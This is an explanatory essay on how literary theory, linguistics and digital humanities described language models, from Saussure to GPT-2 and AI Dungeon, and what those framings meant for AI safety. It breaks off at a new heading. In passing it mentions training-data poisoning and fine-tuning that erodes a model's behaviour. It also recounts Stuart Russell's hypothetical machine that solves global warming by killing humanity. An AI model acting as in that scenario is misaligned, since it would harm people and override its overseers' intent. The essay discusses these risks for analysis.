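# How Literary Theory and the Digital Humanities Described Large Language Models, and What This Meant for AI Safety

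## What a language model does and who tried to describe it

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train them on enormous collections of text, and a trained model can continue almost any writing someone gives it, whether a recipe, a court judgment or a conversation. People from several fields have disagreed about what these models are since OpenAI released an early one, GPT-2, in 2019. Literary scholars brought theories, some a century old, about how writing can have meaning apart from its author. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, had a more practical reason to ask what the models are. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay for the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) wrote that good mental models of AI systems matter for predicting and controlling what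 the systems do. They added that the right way to make an assistant safe depends a good deal on whether it resembles a rigid program, an alien or a digital human.

A *framing* is a description that guides what people expect of language models and what they look for in them. Many framings are metaphors. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) discussed the best known, the "stochastic parrot", as an example of how metaphor shapes debate. All framings describe the same mechanism, which takes a page or two to explain.

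### Predicting the next token

Engineers train a language model to assign a probability to each possible next *token* in a text. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, use a toy alphabet to show how tokens are made. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab, so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, d, which shortens the string to dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The same procedure, run on a large amount of web text, produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, such as the 50,257 in GPT-2.

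A language model generates text in a loop. The model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A short piece of ordinary code then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back into the model. For this reason, Hua and Raley (2023) preferred the word "sampling" to "writing" in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*. Hua, a computer scientist, and Raley, a literary scholar, had read GPT-2's published code file by file, and they stressed how much of what a user experiences depends on the code around the model. One setting in that code, the temperature, controls how random the draw is. At temperatures near zero, GPT-2 becomes deterministic and repetitive.

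The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. If x₁ to xₙ are its tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given", then

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training uses the same quantities. Engineers take existing texts, check what probability the model gave to each token that in fact came next, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so as to make one sum as small as possible. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives this sum, the cross-entropy loss, in a form equivalent to

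L = −Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

where Σ adds up the terms for every token of every text in the training collection. For Meta's Llama 3 models that collection came to about 15 trillion tokens, according to Baptista and colleagues.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of a language model to a 1949 proposal by the mathematician Claude Shannon. It dates some of the first working models to the early 1980s, when engineers used them as parts of systems for tasks such as speech recognition and translation.

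Neither formula contains a term for truth, or for what any writer meant. People who deny that language models understand anything tend to start from this fact. But the loss only sets a target, and doesn't specify what a model must learn to reach it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest of that page well, a model needs the procedure for long multiplication. Both observations are correct, and much of the later argument is about how much weight each deserves.

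### One question in two places

Suppose the words "why is the sky blue?" occur in two texts. In one, two people on a web forum have been insulting each other for a page, and the question is the latest jab. In the other, the question stands at the end of a chapter in a physics textbook, with the answer to follow. A model might give the next token these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | After the forum quarrel | After the textbook chapter |
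|---|---|---|
| "Google" | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| "Because" | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "Sunlight" | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| all other tokens together | 0.53 | 0.299 |

Suppose "it" then follows "Google" with probability 0.60 in the forum quarrel and 0.10 in the textbook. The retort "Google it" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 in the quarrel and 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 in the textbook, so it is 1,800 times more likely in the quarrel. Such differences arise because training reduces the loss. If the real textbook continued with "Sunlight", that token adds −log 0.40, or about 0.9, to the sum. If the model had ignored the setting and given "Sunlight" the forum's probability of 0.02, the token would have added about 3.9. Training therefore moves the parameters towards values that distinguish quarrels from textbooks.

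A model with only this training is a *base model*. It tends to continue a rude exchange rudely, though nobody designed it to be rude, and it has no general tendency to give the textbook's answer rather than the forum's.

Because the last step is a random draw, the same prompt can also produce different texts. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presented a tool that displays the probabilities behind a model's sentences, and described such output as "a text that could have been otherwise". Berry asked two chatbot models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. The 26th token of Gemini's answer had a probability of 11.76%, and the 26th token of GPT-4o's had a probability of 49.27%. A critic who asks why Gemini's answer has that token there is asking about a random draw that would have produced a different one nearly nine times in ten.

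### From base model to assistant

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. It has continued the text as a web page might. The other model, Tülu 3 405B, replies with the dates of Bush's presidency in two short sentences.

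*Post-training*, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, accounts for the difference. A base model can be made to act somewhat like an assistant without it. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, followed by a user's request, so that a helpful reply became the likely continuation. The researchers used the effect shown in the blue-sky example, choosing the surrounding text to get the answer they wanted. Post-training makes the change last by altering the model's parameters.

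The standard method dates from 2022, when OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT and described the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train the model on these with the same next-token loss as before. People then rank several of the model's own answers to a prompt, and engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage scores whole answers, whereas the original training scored one token at a time. Lambert adds that since 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable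 answers, such as math problems.

After all this, the model still runs the same loop, but the text it continues is now a dialogue with an assistant. The *assistant persona* is the character whose replies the model produces. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the model and from the finished product that a company sells.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. Marks and colleagues hold that it refines a character the base model could already produce. Lambert has long argued that it mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but now expects this to hold only for lighter post-training recipes. DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to train the base model, and Lambert expects that share to keep growing across the industry. A description that suited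 GPT-2, which had no post-training, may therefore fit the assistants of 2026 badly, so it matters which models each writer had seen.

### The people who described it

Literary theorists did most of the relevant work before language models existed. Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, point to Roland Barthes, the French critic who proposed in the 1960s that a text gets its meaning from its readers rather than from its author's intentions. Such theories concern writing in general.

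Digital humanists study literature, history and culture with computers, and also study computing with the methods of the humanities. Klein and colleagues, most of whom work in the field, write that humanities scholars usually start with one specific object, such as a poem, a court transcript or a language model, and build a larger theory by interpreting it. Berry notes that the field has a long tradition of making software for readers, such as the text-analysis site Voyant Tools, and that nearly all of this software is designed for finished texts by human authors. Digital humanists therefore already had the skills to analyze language models, but their tools were not suited to the text the models produced.

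Computational linguists and AI ethicists wrote the most famous description of a language model, though readers sometimes attribute it to literary theory. The linguist Emily Bender and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru were joint first authors of the 2021 paper that called a language model a stochastic parrot, a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. They presented it at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. A TIME profile described Bender as "first and foremost, a linguist". In a lecture to humanities scholars, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) lists her doctoral training in syntax and sociolinguistics and her work since 2016 on the social effects of language technology.

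Humanists took up the paper after it appeared. Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, in *Join Us* (2021), announced a discussion that October between two of its authors and three digital humanists, and said that humanities scholars who use language technology were only beginning to discuss it. An issue of the centre's journal, Startwords' *Parrots*, considered the paper in relation to the computational humanities. The literary scholar Lauren Goodlad used the phrase in a letter to the editor about chatbots and universities, and suggested that the Modern Language Association, the main society of literary scholars in the United States, might invite Gebru to speak. The parrot image came from linguists and ethicists, though their work overlaps with the humanities. Bender's lecture, for example, draws on Saussure and on the philosopher of interpretation Paul Ricœur.

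Alignment researchers come from a different tradition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety, the wider field around alignment, to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Later researchers turned that worry into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors. Some of the field's best-known accounts of language models appeared as blog posts. In one from 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus called the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra.

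Ethicists and safety researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI ethics or AI safety from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They sorted the papers by keywords and did not treat literary scholars as a separate camp. They also counted only conference publications, which leaves out blog posts like janus's. In a post that OODA Loop excerpted, Bender rejects the common talk of a "schism" between the camps as ahistorical.

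### Priority, influence, help and hindrance

It is tempting to ask simply who was right about language models. Two narrower tests are easier to apply.

Credit for an idea goes to the group that published it first. Dates usually settle which group that was, although someone still has to judge whether two writers had the same idea. A critic who declared the author absent from novels had not predicted anything about a computer program. Influence is a separate question, because people can publish first and go unread. Showing influence requires some trace, such as a citation, an acknowledgement or a person who worked in both fields. Marks and colleagues, for instance, claim no originality for their view of the assistant as a character and name six earlier sources for it, none of them by a literary scholar. They offer the six only as examples, so the omission is weak evidence that literary scholars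 had no influence, but it agrees with what humanists report. Klein and colleagues write that humanities research on AI "is rarely read or cited beyond humanities fields". They give no citation count for this, but they do cite a survey of FAccT, a conference much closer to their concerns than alignment research is. Philosophy was the only humanities discipline prominent enough to have its own category in the survey, with 11% of the papers. In August 2026 Goodlad was still arguing, in an interview for University of California Press, *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, that literary criticism has a good deal to add to the understanding of generative AI.

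The other test is whether a framing was useful. A framing helps if it led people to expect or look for a harmful behaviour that was later observed, or if it suggested a safeguard. Someone who thinks a base model continues whatever text it is given will expect it to respond to abuse with more abuse, and will check for this before releasing it to the public, whereas someone who thinks of it as a store of answers has no reason to check. A framing hinders if it ruled out something that later happened, or drew attention away from it. The store-of-answers framing would also hinder, because it rules out a fluent but false reply that nobody stored.

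A crude metaphor for a language model may lead people to look in the right place, while an accurate account of the mechanism may give them no particular expectation about what the model will do next. The same framing can also help with one harm and hinder with another, so its usefulness has to be tested separately for each harm.

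## Theories of writing without an author, 1916 to 2018

The ideas that humanists later applied to language models start with Ferdinand de Saussure, a Swiss linguist. Saussure lectured on general linguistics between 1907 and 1911, according to EBSCO's *Course in General Linguistics by Ferdinand de Saussure*, and after his death two colleagues turned the lectures into a book, published in 1916. Saussure described human languages, and the literary critics who followed him wrote mostly about human authors. Only the novelist Italo Calvino discussed a writing machine at length. Applying the others' theories to such a machine requires inference, which is strained in places.

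### Saussure's system of differences

In *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), Saussure distinguished *langue*, the system of signs that a community shares, from *parole*, a single act of speaking. People absorb langue passively as children and cannot change it on their own. Nobody has all of it, because it "exists perfectly only within a collectivity". Saussure described parole as individual, wilful and intellectual, since speakers use the shared system to express their own thoughts.

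Saussure also argued that a word's meaning depends on the other words in its language. If a language were a list of names for things people could already tell apart, as many people assume, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language. But French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat, while English has *sheep* and *mutton*. A French speaker and an English speaker can point at the same animal with *mouton* and *sheep*, yet the two words differ in what Saussure called *value*, because English has a separate word for the meat. German likewise has two verbs, *mieten* for renting a house from someone and *vermieten* for renting one out, where French has only *louer*. Saussure compared a word to the knight in chess. Players who lose the piece can replace it with any object, as long as they give it the same role in the game.

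Saussure's most quoted conclusion is that "in language there are only differences without positive terms". On the same page, he limited this claim to sounds and ideas considered separately, and called the pairing of a sound with an idea "a positive fact". This matters for models trained only on text, because they receive the written forms and no separate supply of ideas. Saussure also remarked that people who hear an unknown language perceive its sounds but remain outside the social fact because they don't understand them. His work is therefore hard to cite in support of the view that the pattern of forms is enough.

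Langue and parole fit a language model only in part. A system trained on the writing of millions of people may well contain more of a langue than any one speaker does. A sentence that it draws at random from a list of probabilities is a particular use of the language, as parole is, but nobody willed it in Saussure's sense. *The question of AI authorship* (Duman, van Heerden and Bas, 2026) suggests that language models learn and illustrate Saussure's self-contained system, and that whether a text came from a human or an AI matters less once readers treat the text as detached. That works as an account of langue, but it leaves out the speaker's will, which Saussure considered part of parole.

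### From difference to arithmetic

Saussure called language a type of algebra, but he did no calculations. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, did them in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to find out how efficiently engineers could encode a message. This depends on how predictable the message is, which Shannon explored by using chance to produce imitations of English. He opened a book at random and copied a word, then turned to another page, read until he found the same word, and copied the word after it. He repeated this with each new word. One result begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character". Each pair of neighboring words is plausible, but the whole is meaningless. GPT-2 also generates text by repeatedly choosing a next word, but it bases each choice on many preceding words,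 while Shannon used only one.

Shannon measured the information in a message by the other messages the sender could have chosen. A choice between two equally likely messages carries one bit, and a choice among eight carries three. Saussure had also defined an item by its alternatives, but he meant these differences to explain meaning. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

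The linguist Roman Jakobson, a leading structuralist, brought the two lines of work together. Structuralists studied language, and later myths and novels, as systems of differences, as Saussure had. In 1952 Jakobson, Gunnar Fant and Morris Halle proposed that twelve yes-or-no features, such as nasal or not nasal, distinguish the speech sounds of the world's languages. Each answer could count as one of Shannon's bits. Their evidence included spectrograms, pictures of sound made with a technique developed at Bell Labs. The historian Bernard Dionysius Geoghegan traces the wider alliance in *Code*, and Farrell's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) retells a story from the book. The economist Wassily Leontief had left a diagram of inputs and outputs on the blackboard of a Harvard lecture hall where Jakobson was about to teach. Jakobson stopped his students from erasing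 it and lectured from it, explaining that the problems were the same in both fields. Farrell adds that Geoghegan is skeptical about how much good the alliance did.

Jakobson drew on engineering to study language, but ideas also passed from linguistics to engineering, through the American structural linguist Zellig Harris. In 1954 Harris proposed to describe a language entirely by which of its elements occur near which others. Such a description, he wrote, "is complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". The British linguist J. R. Firth expressed the same intuition in 1957, writing that one knows a word "by the company it keeps". The idea that words in similar surroundings have similar meanings is called the *distributional hypothesis*. Alvarado (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know*, quotes both men and argues that their hypothesis became the foundation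 of large language models. He also points out that it set aside the author's intention and the situation that speakers and listeners share.

Saussure's sheep can show how the hypothesis becomes arithmetic. Suppose someone goes through a small collection of English texts and counts how often *sheep*, *goat* and *mutton* occur within a few words of *hill*, *farm* and *gravy* (the counts are invented):

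| | near "hill" | near "farm" | near "gravy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sheep | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| goat | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| mutton | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Each row is a *vector*, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with three dimensions. The usual measure of how alike two words are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a|, the length of the arrow, is √(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²). With counts like these the cosine runs from 0, for words that share no surroundings, to 1, for words whose surroundings have the same proportions. The arrow for *sheep* has length 7, the one for *goat* 9 and the one for *mutton* 7, so

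- sheep and goat: (48 + 12 + 2) / 63 = 0.98
- sheep and mutton: (12 + 9 + 12) / 49 = 0.67
- goat and mutton: (16 + 12 + 6) / 63 = 0.54

The counts put *sheep* closer to *goat* than to *mutton*, although nobody entered a fact about animals or food.

Saussure held that if one of several related words disappeared, its content would go to its competitors. If English speakers gave up *mutton* and used *sheep* for the meat too, as the French do with *mouton*, *sheep* would take over the counts for *mutton* and its row would become 8, 6, 8. Its similarity to *goat* would drop from 0.98 to 96 / (9 × √164), or 0.83, even though neither the row for *goat* nor the animals had changed.

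The arithmetic is still cruder than the theory. It counts only written forms, and it measures how similar the contexts of two words are, which is not quite the same as how similar their meanings are. *Hot* and *cold*, for example, are opposites but appear in many of the same contexts.

### Judging a text without asking its author

While Shannon was working on his theory, two Americans, the critic W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, were attacking the habit of explaining poems by what the poet had meant. *The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1954), first published in 1946, argues that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what he was trying to do. If he failed, the poem is poor evidence of his aim, and a critic who looks for that aim in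 letters and diaries has stopped judging the poem. The essay's test case is a line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", which resembles a line by John Donne. Eliot was alive, so a critic could have written to ask whether he had Donne in mind, but Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that his answer would have nothing to do with the poem.

Wimsatt and Beardsley wrote that judging a poem is like judging a pudding or a machine, because one demands that it work. On this view, a reader could judge a computer's poem as she judges Eliot's. Duman and colleagues ask whether people might learn to read machine-generated texts in that way. Wimsatt and Beardsley's essay presents two obstacles to this. First, they took it as an axiom that a poem does not come into existence by accident and that a designing mind is its cause. (Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels went much further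 in 1982 and argued that marks nobody intended are not language at all.) Second, Wimsatt and Beardsley exempted "practical messages" from their argument, because these succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention behind them. Most of what people ask of a chatbot is practical. When someone asks how much of a medicine to take, the argument does not justify ignoring who, if anyone, means the answer.

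Another of their remarks was easier to carry over. They wrote that even a short lyric has a speaker in a situation, and that readers should credit its thoughts to that speaker first and to the author only by biographical inference. In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the critic Wayne Booth added a figure between the speaker and the author, the *implied author*, whom a reader infers from the whole book. The Estonian dictionary site Sõnaveeb quotes his definition of this figure as a created version of the real man and "the sum of his own choices". Booth was building on an older remark about George Eliot, which Ogden reproduces. According to that remark, a reader who finishes one of her novels is left with a "second self" who writes the books, rather than any of the characters, while the historical woman stays safely hidden behind it.

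Booth needed the idea of an implied author because he thought many of the founders of modern fiction were wrong to believe that a novelist could stay neutral and vanish from the book. Chekhov, for example, said he was neither liberal nor conservative and wished only to be a free artist, but within a few sentences he called freedom from violence and lying his holy of holies. Booth argued that a writer who gives up one scale of values relies on another. If he was right, readers won't find machine text neutral either. They will infer someone with tastes and principles from the wording, whatever produced it. But Booth's definition fits machine text less well, because part of the wording comes from random draws that nobody chose. The implied author of a chatbot's answer is therefore much better evidence about the answer than about the system behind it.

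### ELIZA, and Calvino's writing machine

By 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a program that people could talk to by typing. It searched each sentence for a keyword and applied a rule to rephrase the sentence. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could reply "Your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. It used no probabilities learned from text.

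The paper that introduced Weizenbaum's program explained why its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a patient says he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the remark has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. Users made the same assumption about the program, so its ignorance looked like technique. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He was equally alarmed by psychiatrists who thought such programs could treat patients. Short exposure to a simple program, he wrote, could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

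This tendency to credit a program with understanding because it sounds as if it understands is now called the *ELIZA effect*. The secretary's reaction troubled Weizenbaum because she knew ELIZA was a program. If knowing this does not protect people, telling users that they are talking to a machine is a weak safeguard. Weizenbaum was an engineer reporting what he saw, and his account gave a more definite warning of harm to users than any of the literary theories did.

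In November 1967 Calvino toured Italian cities with a lecture on machines and literature, *Cybernetics and Ghosts*. He credited Shannon, Wiener, von Neumann and Turing with changing our picture of thought, and noted that linguists had begun to speak of codes, messages and entropy. He also described the Oulipo, a French group of writers and mathematicians whose founder, Raymond Queneau, had published a kit for making sonnets. Queneau wrote ten sonnets and let the reader take each of the fourteen lines from any of the ten, which allows 10¹⁴ different poems. Choosing one line doesn't affect which lines can come next, whereas each word a language model chooses changes the probabilities of the words that follow.

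Calvino concluded from this that human writers "are already writing machines", at least when things are going well. He reasoned that literature as he knew it was a series of attempts to make one word stay put after another by following rules, mostly unstated ones that writers picked up from examples. He also held that the personality readers find in a book is a product of the writing, and that a machine with suitable instructions could produce an author's unmistakable "personality" or adjust it from one work to the next.

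That passage now brings to mind a language model, which also picks up unstated rules from examples and can write as one character after another. Calvino was the first of the writers discussed so far to describe a machine like this. But he was wrong to say that it would not be worth the trouble of building. He was also wrong to expect that it would begin as a classicist, good at sonnets and at novels that follow all the rules, and would later feel a need for disorder and turn avant-garde.

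The second half of the lecture is about readers. Calvino borrowed a theory of puns from the art historians Ernst Kris and Ernst Gombrich, who took it from Freud. In this theory, a person plays with words that sound alike until one combination happens to release a half-buried idea. Calvino thought poetry worked the same way. A machine could run through all the permutations, but one of them would become poetry only through its effect on a person with a consciousness and an unconscious, surrounded by the "hidden ghosts" of the individual and of society. Calvino thought that what the reader adds makes the words literature, whereas Weizenbaum regarded it as a delusion.

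### Barthes and Foucault

Roland Barthes's *The Death of the Author* also appeared in 1967. It is often dated to 1968, when the French text came out, but the English version was published a year earlier, according to *1967: The Birth of "The Death of the Author"*. Barthes began with a sentence about Woman, her sudden fears and irrational whims, from a Balzac story in which a man has disguised himself as a woman. He asked whether the speaker was the deceived hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author with his literary ideas of femininity, or the common wisdom of the time, and answered that nobody can ever know. A text, he wrote, is "a tissue of citations" from countless cultural sources. He replaced the Author with the *scriptor*, who comes into being with the text and has no passions, only an enormous dictionary to draw on. He thought linguistics had supplied the proof, since the word "I" refers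 only to whoever is saying it. For Barthes, a text comes together in its reader.

This describes GPT-2 very closely, but Barthes meant it to be just as true of Balzac, so it cannot explain how a machine's writing differs from a person's. He was also writing about language that people use "no longer in order to act directly upon reality", which excludes instructions, diagnoses and computer code, much as Wimsatt and Beardsley's exemption does. And he told critics that trying to "decipher" a text is useless once the Author is gone. That may be good advice for readers of Balzac, but an engineer who followed it would stop asking why a model had produced a threat and would never look at its training data.

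In *What is an Author?* (1969), the philosopher and historian Michel Foucault thought it too easy to repeat that the author had disappeared, and asked what an author's name does. *Foucault on the 'Question of the Author'* identifies Barthes's essay as the chief context of the lecture. Discovering that Shakespeare was not born in the house that tourists visit would not change how his name functions, but discovering that he did not write the sonnets would. This is because the name groups certain texts together and affects how people receive them. Foucault called this role the *author function* and observed that many texts lack it. A private letter has a signer and a contract has a guarantor, but neither has an author.

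Foucault also gave the function a history, arguing that texts acquired real authors when the authorities wanted someone to punish, and that ownership came later. In the Middle Ages, readers trusted a medical text if it carried a name such as Hippocrates, but accepted stories without one. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries this reversed, and readers came to trust science for its methods but wanted to know who had written a poem, when and where. Foucault ended by calling the author a figure that marks "the manner in which we fear the proliferation of meaning".

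Foucault's account applies to machines better than Barthes's because it covers ordinary and official texts and addresses who is responsible for them. Duman and colleagues report a consensus among publishers that a language model cannot be an author because nobody can hold it responsible for the work. The publishers are applying what Foucault called the author function. In his conclusion, Foucault also proposed that scholars ask "under what conditions, and in what forms can something like a subject appear" in discourse, rather than start from a free subject who gives meaning to things. Someone studying how an assistant persona arises from a text predictor could ask the same question. But neither Foucault nor Barthes offered a way to predict what such a subject would do.

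### Word vectors reach the humanities

In 2013 researchers at Google released word2vec, a program that learns vectors by training a small neural network to predict words from their neighbors. Such vectors compress the counts of how often words appear near each other. In a typical case given by Alvarado, a vocabulary of 200,000 words is reduced to 200 numbers per word. In one widely used set of vectors, from Stanford's GloVe project, the words nearest to *queen* include *princess*, *lady*, *Elizabeth* and *king*. The vectors can also be added and subtracted, and *king* − *man* + *woman* gives a vector near *queen*.

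The individual numbers in such a vector have no meaning on their own, unlike the columns for *hill* and *gravy*. The blogger deontologistics, in *Computation and its Connotations*, notes that two networks that start from different random numbers but learn from the same texts tend to arrive at the same relations between words. He considered this the clearest vindication of Saussure anyone had produced, and thought people in the humanities "should be all over this". The vectors support Saussure's claim that relations between words carry a great deal of meaning, but they are less informative about the other half of his sign, the ideas, which reach the network only through the writing of people who already had them.

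Some digital humanists did adopt the method. Ryan Heuser, a literary scholar at Stanford, used vectors trained on eighteenth-century books to examine the poet Edward Young's claim that learning is to genius as riches are to virtue. In vector arithmetic, the analogy implies that *virtue* − *riches* + *learning* should be close to *genius*. In 2018 Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee instead trained models to predict the gender of fictional characters from the words novelists used about them. They found that the predictions became less accurate for books closer to the present, which meant that novelists were describing men and women in less distinct terms. Michael Gavin engaged most with theory, in a 2018 article in *Critical Inquiry* that connected word vectors with William Empson, a critic famous for his study of ambiguity in poetry.

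Nearly all of this work used the model to learn about books. Few literary theorists theorized about the model itself, and the scholar Leif Weatherby, who has since tried to revive structuralism for that purpose, gives three reasons, which deontologistics summarizes. First, Noam Chomsky, once Harris's student, had turned linguistics towards innate grammar, and structuralism survived mainly in departments that cared more about culture than about language. Second, the poststructuralists in those departments, above all Jacques Derrida, attacked the idea of a closed system of signs and paid little attention to the formal languages of mathematics and computing. Third, humanists had come to define the human as whatever machines cannot yet do, a habit that Weatherby calls *remainder humanism*.

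The first two reasons fit the dates. Much of the evidence for the third comes from the quarrels over AI that followed ChatGPT, so it explains the silence of 2013 less well. A commenter on Farrell's post, who had studied in Bologna when Umberto Eco taught there, suggested another reason that is more flattering to the theorists. According to the commenter, they had tried to explain meaning without reference to anyone's mind and had given up, because even simple sentences forced readers to guess what the speaker was trying to say. If so, some theorists ignored the new evidence for structuralism because they thought they already knew where structuralism failed.

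Word2vec also gave critics little to read, because its output was lists of numbers. It had a single vector for the word *bank*, whether the word meant a riverbank or a financial institution. The *transformer*, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, adjusts each word's vector to the words around it. OpenAI used this design to build GPT-2, which wrote whole pages of prose.

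## The first scholarly readings of GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with samples of the model's writing. In the most famous one, which the company had picked from a set of outputs, a scientist finds a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI held back the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, until November because it feared that people would use it for disinformation and hate speech. Until then, critics had to judge the full model by samples OpenAI had chosen.

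### Playing AI Dungeon

In December 2019 Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released *AI Dungeon 2*, a text game in which the player types any action and GPT-2 narrates what happens next. Walton had trained the model further on choose-your-own-adventure stories. By mid-February the game had more than a million players. Hua and Raley, who later read GPT-2's code, published a study of the game in *Digital Humanities Quarterly* in 2020. They started from OpenAI's unicorn prompt so they could compare a story they had steered line by line with one that OpenAI had only selected from GPT-2's output.

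In their first attempt, an explorer massacred the unicorns. They then tried to play as the only surviving unicorn, which was seeking revenge, but the game did not reliably treat the player as nonhuman. They went back to the prompt and eventually got a story about an American inventor who makes a weapon from unicorn blood.

Players steered the story mainly through the game's commands. "Revert" took the story back to an earlier point, and "alter" let the player rewrite the model's text. "Remember" stored a note that the game fed to the model at every step. Without such a note, GPT-2 received at most the last eight exchanges, so its input left out anything established earlier. When Hua and Raley stored the fact that the player was a unicorn, the model produced a plausible non-human hero. It had also made the inventor a man. After they changed one pronoun, the model wrote, without further edits,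 that "she has bred the first unicorn calves".

These commands changed the model's input text, as the forum quarrel and the textbook did in the blue-sky example, and left its parameters unchanged. Hua and Raley remarked in passing that a player could store Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in the game's memory. They called the idea science-fictional and did not try it, but AI companies now do something similar with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that their software places before a conversation.

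In another experiment, Hua and Raley trained a smaller GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, for an hour on gibberish from an online version of Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel". Afterwards it answered even sensible prompts with nonsense. They treated this as a lesson in overfitting, which happens when a model matches a small dataset too closely. But an hour of gibberish had also undone the English that GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text, which is a reason to worry that further training could undo a model's good behavior too.

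Hua and Raley's main argument was about who should test language models. GLUE, the usual benchmark of the time, scored models on nine sets of language tasks and was of little use for judging open-ended writing. A program that imitates Shakespeare's sonnets can be compared with the originals, but GPT-2 had learned from some eight million web pages and had no single original to match. Players could test it in ways that nobody had planned. They posted the game's oddities on a Reddit forum with 31,000 members and worked out together how it functioned. Hua and Raley called this "citizen NLP" (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). They urged humanists to help build and test models, rather than come in at the end to judge the output as if it were entered for a creative writing prize.

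They did see some risks, including bias, misuse and the deliberate poisoning of a model's training. They also cited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist prominent in alignment, who imagined a machine that is told to solve global warming and might do it by killing all the humans. So at least two humanists were reading alignment work in 2020. Their answer to Russell was the game itself, in which a person approves, changes or revokes each step. That works well in a story, where any step can be undone, but an AI agent can't revert an email it has already sent. They put one of the players' most relevant discoveries in a footnote, as a joke about how quickly almost everyone learned that the game's AI was "quite depraved".

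In *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December*, Mitchell (2022) pointed out that an *AI Dungeon* player who meets a strange sentence can delete it or ask for another, and so never has to think about why the model wrote it. Mitchell, a games scholar in Singapore, drew on the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky's idea of defamiliarization, which means making a thing strange and difficult so that people really perceive it. He preferred *Project December*, which Jason Rohrer had built on the same models. Its players bought a fixed number of credits for a "personality matrix" and talked to it until its sentences broke up and it "died". Mitchell thought this prepared players to reflect on the technology. Some may have become attached instead, since one proposed that the program warn a matrix before it died so that it could have its "last words".

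On April 26, 2021, Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, added a filter to stop the game from generating sexual content involving minors. It had not warned the players, who filled Reddit and Discord with examples of innocent text that they said the filter would block. Mitchell took the company's surprise as a sign that it had never looked critically at its own technology. The episode also shows a weakness in citizen testing, since players report what annoys them, and someone who asked for harmful content has no reason to report that the model supplied it.

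### Essays worth an A

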